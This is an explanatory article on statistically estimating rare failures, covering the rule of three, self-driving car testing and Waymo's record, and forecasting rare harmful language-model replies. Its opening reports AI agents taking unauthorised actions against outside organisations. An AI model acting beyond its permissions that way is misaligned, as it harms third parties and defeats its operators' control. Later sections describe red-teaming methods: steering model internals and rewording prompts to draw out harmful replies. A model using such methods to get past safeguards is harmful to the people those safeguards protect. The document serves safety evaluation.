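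OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations. Earlier tool-fault tests such as ReliabilityBench gave no warning of this because they measure how agents cope with broken tools, not whether agents stay within their permissions.

A company that wants to predict failures from tool faults could start by measuring how often those faults occur in its own service. Its logs should show most timeouts and error messages, but a false success message looks exactly like a real one. The company could estimate how common false ones are by comparing a random sample of confirmations with the reservation database. It could then inject faults in the proportions it found and check whether the predicted number of false confirmations matches the number customers receive.

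## How can tests estimate failures too rare to appear in them?

If a company compares a random sample of its agent's confirmations with the reservation database and finds no false ones, a simple rule gives an upper limit on how common false confirmations could be. To estimate anything much rarer, developers have to extrapolate, for example by making tests more dangerous than real use or by studying the prompts most likely to fail. Forecasts from several of these methods agree fairly well with larger tests, but the studies didn't compare them with failures in real use. The long crash record of self-driving cars supports some of what earlier scenario tests suggested, but it also includes behaviour that testing missed.

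### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability $p$, and testers run $n$ independent trials drawn at random from real use. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

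$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, which is 3 divided by the number of trials. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 uses would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a failure.

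A system that fails once in 2,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 trials 22% of the time. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4,700 trials to claim a failure rate below 0.1%. If they fix the bug, they have a new system, and strictly speaking they must start counting trials again from zero.

The rule also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, 3/n is a bound on the rate of failures they notice, and the bound on the rate of all failures is 6/n.

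### Why 3,000 clean catalogue entries don't give the same bound

Suppose the 3,000 trials are the entries in a failure catalogue, and the system passes them all. Its failure rate on the catalogue is zero, with no statistical uncertainty, because the testers tried every entry. But the 5% in the derivation is the chance that a random sample of real uses contains no failures. The catalogue entries are not a random sample of real uses, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

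In the airline example, the catalogue covered only 5.5% of customers' requests. Even if the testers had drawn 3,000 cases at random from the covered requests, the 0.1% bound would apply only to those requests. The system could fail on a tenth of the others and still pass every test.

Many catalogues also contain near-copies. If the 3,000 entries are 30 basic cases with different names and dates, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is 10%.

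Finding no failures on hard cases can be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than finding none on ordinary cases. If each entry were at least as likely to cause a failure as a typical real request, 3/n would overstate the failure rate. But the testers would need evidence for that assumption other than the test result. OpenAI's models passed all the Challenging Prompts about extremism but still produced extremist content in use.

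### Targets that testing can't reach

The rule of three also shows when testing becomes impractical. Aviation engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years of testing one copy or 342 years of testing 1,000 copies at once.

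Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether having separate teams write three versions of a program, and taking the majority answer, could get around the problem. Suppose each version fails on one request in 100,000, which 300,000 trials without a failure could confirm. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on only about 3 requests in 10 billion.

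The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer. If each version also fails in 1% of the cases where another one does, joint failures are about a thousand times as common as they would be under independence. To rule this out, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli point out that this takes as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

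Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities that represent an observer's degree of belief. If the observer starts with no strong opinion and the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is about

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one in a million chance of running a billion. Anyone who wants to be confident of a billion failure-free hours must therefore test for that long or be almost convinced before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini examined other grounds for confidence, such as careful development and the record of similar products, and thought them too weak to justify that much confidence.

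This doesn't rule out statistical testing for less demanding targets. A chat service that wants to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 turns needs 300,000 random turns without a failure, which a large company can collect in a day. (Grading them accurately is harder.)

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Self-driving cars fall between these two cases. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 3.9 million miles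 without a reported injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers.

Those miles would have to come from one system in the conditions where the company plans to use it. If the developer changes the software every few weeks, the evidence from the early miles becomes less relevant.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tried to reduce the test distance by making the traffic more dangerous. They built a simulation of ordinary traffic from records of human driving, then trained some of the simulated drivers to act dangerously at critical moments, such as by cutting in just ahead of the car under test. They corrected the result with importance weighting, applied to drivers' actions instead of classes of request. If a cut-in is 1,000 times as likely in the dangerous traffic as in ordinary traffic,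 a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. They also used it on test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. But they checked the method's accuracy against longer simulations of ordinary traffic, not against crashes on public roads. If the traffic model makes sudden cut-ins ten times too rare, the forecast rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about ten times too low. Comparing it with the longer simulation wouldn't reveal the error, because both use the same model. Weighting also can't account for a hazard that the simulation leaves out.

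### Waymo's scenario tests and its crash record

The self-driving company Waymo used scenario tests as evidence before it had driven enough miles to measure its rate of serious crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the result didn't change.

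Waymo (2023) cited this study and its collision-avoidance tests, together with data from its first million miles without a human driver, as evidence that its cars can reduce injuries and deaths. The company now has a much longer record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with these crash rates:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
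|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports for the same cities. Waymo adjusts it for the areas where its cars drive most and, in the first row, for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The scenario tests correctly predicted the general direction of the results and one weakness. Front-to-rear crashes show one of the smallest improvements, with 88 injury crashes compared with the 169 predicted by the benchmark. Intersections had 15, compared with a predicted 404. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the benchmark's. As the reconstructions had suggested, a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

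But the tests didn't predict the crash rate. The share of crashes that the simulated car avoided (84 of 91, or 92%) measures something different from the 95% reduction in serious crashes, though the two percentages are close. The reconstructions all began with crashes that human drivers had, so they couldn't reveal crashes that only a self-driving car would have. Waymo has also changed its software and expanded to other cities since then.

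The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has independently examined Waymo's record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that rate was 68% below the human rate across four markets, although it was higher in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

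The record is still better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody dies and the system doesn't change. Waymo's last category combines deaths with serious injuries. The published percentages imply only about three such crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to almost three times that rate.

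A system with a low crash rate can also have a serious defect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 events in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Some drove past ramp-closure signs, and others drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. It had released the software with this defect despite whatever tests it ran beforehand.

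Five of the events happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. Failures that cluster like this aren't independent, so thousands of trouble-free freeway trips on other days would have given false reassurance. The crash table wouldn't have shown the problem either, because its benchmark excludes freeways and a car can drive through a construction zone without hitting anything.

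Waymo resumed freeway driving in June, but the problem continued after the repair. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after further construction-zone incidents, and that the company issued another recall over closed lanes.

An earlier Waymo recall concerned cars that passed stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. To use the rule of three to bound the violation rate since then, one would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met and whether every violation would have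 been noticed.

### Extrapolating from the prompts most likely to fail

Language models handle far more requests than cars make trips. OpenAI's deployment simulation can't measure known misbehaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day could have about 5,000 cases a day.

A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from a small test. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This lets them compare prompts even if none has yet caused a failure.

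They then ask how bad the worst prompt is likely to be in a larger set. For each prompt with elicitation probability $p$, they calculate a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ lies on a straight line:

$$\log(\text{share above } \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line gives

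$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}, \quad \text{where } k = -\tfrac{1}{a} \text{ and } C = e^{b/a}.$$

(The slope $a$ is negative. One intermediate line in the paper has the wrong sign for $b$, but this formula follows from the fitted line.)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides $-\log Q$ by the same amount. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the last two are forecasts:

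| Number of prompts, $n$ | Value of $-\log Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Small errors in the test can become large errors in the forecast. If the second value had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60.

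The method works only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts and the ten most failure-prone test prompts are extreme enough for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model's answers, but they didn't test how accurate the forecasts remain when this happens.

In the main experiments, a Claude model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and their average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250.

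These figures are for the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. Even a forecast that is 50 times too high may therefore still be close to zero. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error was about a factor of 1.5.

A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and when they started from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

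All these checks compare a small test with a larger one. The "deployments" were more prompts from the same Claude model, so the results support extrapolating from small sets to large ones but provide little evidence about what real users would ask.

### Estimating rare replies to a single prompt

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of replies per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way. They alter the model's internal signals to make it more willing to give harmful replies, collect replies from this altered version, and weight them:

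$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\Pr(\text{reply } i \mid \text{original model})}{\Pr(\text{reply } i \mid \text{altered model})}\,h_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of replies, and $h_i$ is 1 if a grader judges reply $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Feng and colleagues weighted other drivers' actions in the same way, but here the weights apply to the model's own replies.

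Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. Testing one reply per request would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce a harmful reply.

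The weighted estimates mostly agreed with brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the brute-force runs had only 10,000 replies per prompt. By the rule of three, a run of that size with no harmful replies shows only that the chance of one is probably below 0.03%. Angell and colleagues left such prompts out of the comparison. Some of their published estimates are far below 0.03%, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no brute-force run of this size could confirm them. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

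The estimated risk depended heavily on wording. Llama had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards, the worst version had a 28% chance of getting a harmful reply. An estimate for one wording may therefore be nearly useless for a question that users can ask in many ways.

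To forecast the worst case among new prompts, Angell and colleagues use

$$\Pr(\text{at least one of } n \text{ prompts has a risk above } \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose estimated risk is no higher than $\tau$. They split 7,725 reworded prompts at random, estimated $F$ from 30% of them and made accurate forecasts for the other 70%. This is an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the second group is little more than twice the size of the first. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every original question also has versions in both groups. They didn't test the forecasts on real users' prompts either.

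### Multiplying queries by a failure probability

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also samples the same prompts repeatedly but offers a much simpler conversion to real use:

$$\text{expected failures} = \text{number of queries} \times \text{failure probability}.$$

The main test uses 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. Four models each answer every prompt 100 times at a setting that nearly always selects the most likely next word. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, complied with requests it should have refused in 14.14% of its replies. At that rate, 100,000 queries would produce about 14,140 such failures.

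Broadwater says the formula assumes that queries fail independently, but the expected number of failures doesn't depend on independence. If failures come in clusters, some days will be much worse than others, but the long-run average is the same. The formula does require the average query in use to be as likely to fail as the average test prompt. AIR-BENCH contains requests that probe a model's safeguards, and most people ask for other things. If one real query in 1,000 resembles these prompts, 100,000 queries would produce about 14 such failures, plus an unknown number from the rest. Because the actual share of such queries is missing, the larger number is a forecast only for a service whose users all send prompts like those in the benchmark.

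Angell and colleagues use the same multiplication correctly in an example with a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful reply. The expected number is one a day, because here the probability applies to the queries they count. (The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, not 100%.)

Repeating the prompts also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If Gemma's 9,000 replies were independent samples of all possible safety prompts, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. But if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the 9,000 replies provide little more information than 90 would, and the margin is about 7 points. A better estimate for other prompts requires testing more prompts, because more repetitions only improve the estimate for these 90.

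The measured failure rate also depends on the definition of failure. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, which counts as failure under Broadwater's broad definition but not under the strict one, which covers only harmful replies. Broadwater compares repeated sampling with a shallower test of the same prompts and uses no production data, so the study can't show which definition, if either, matches the failures users would report.
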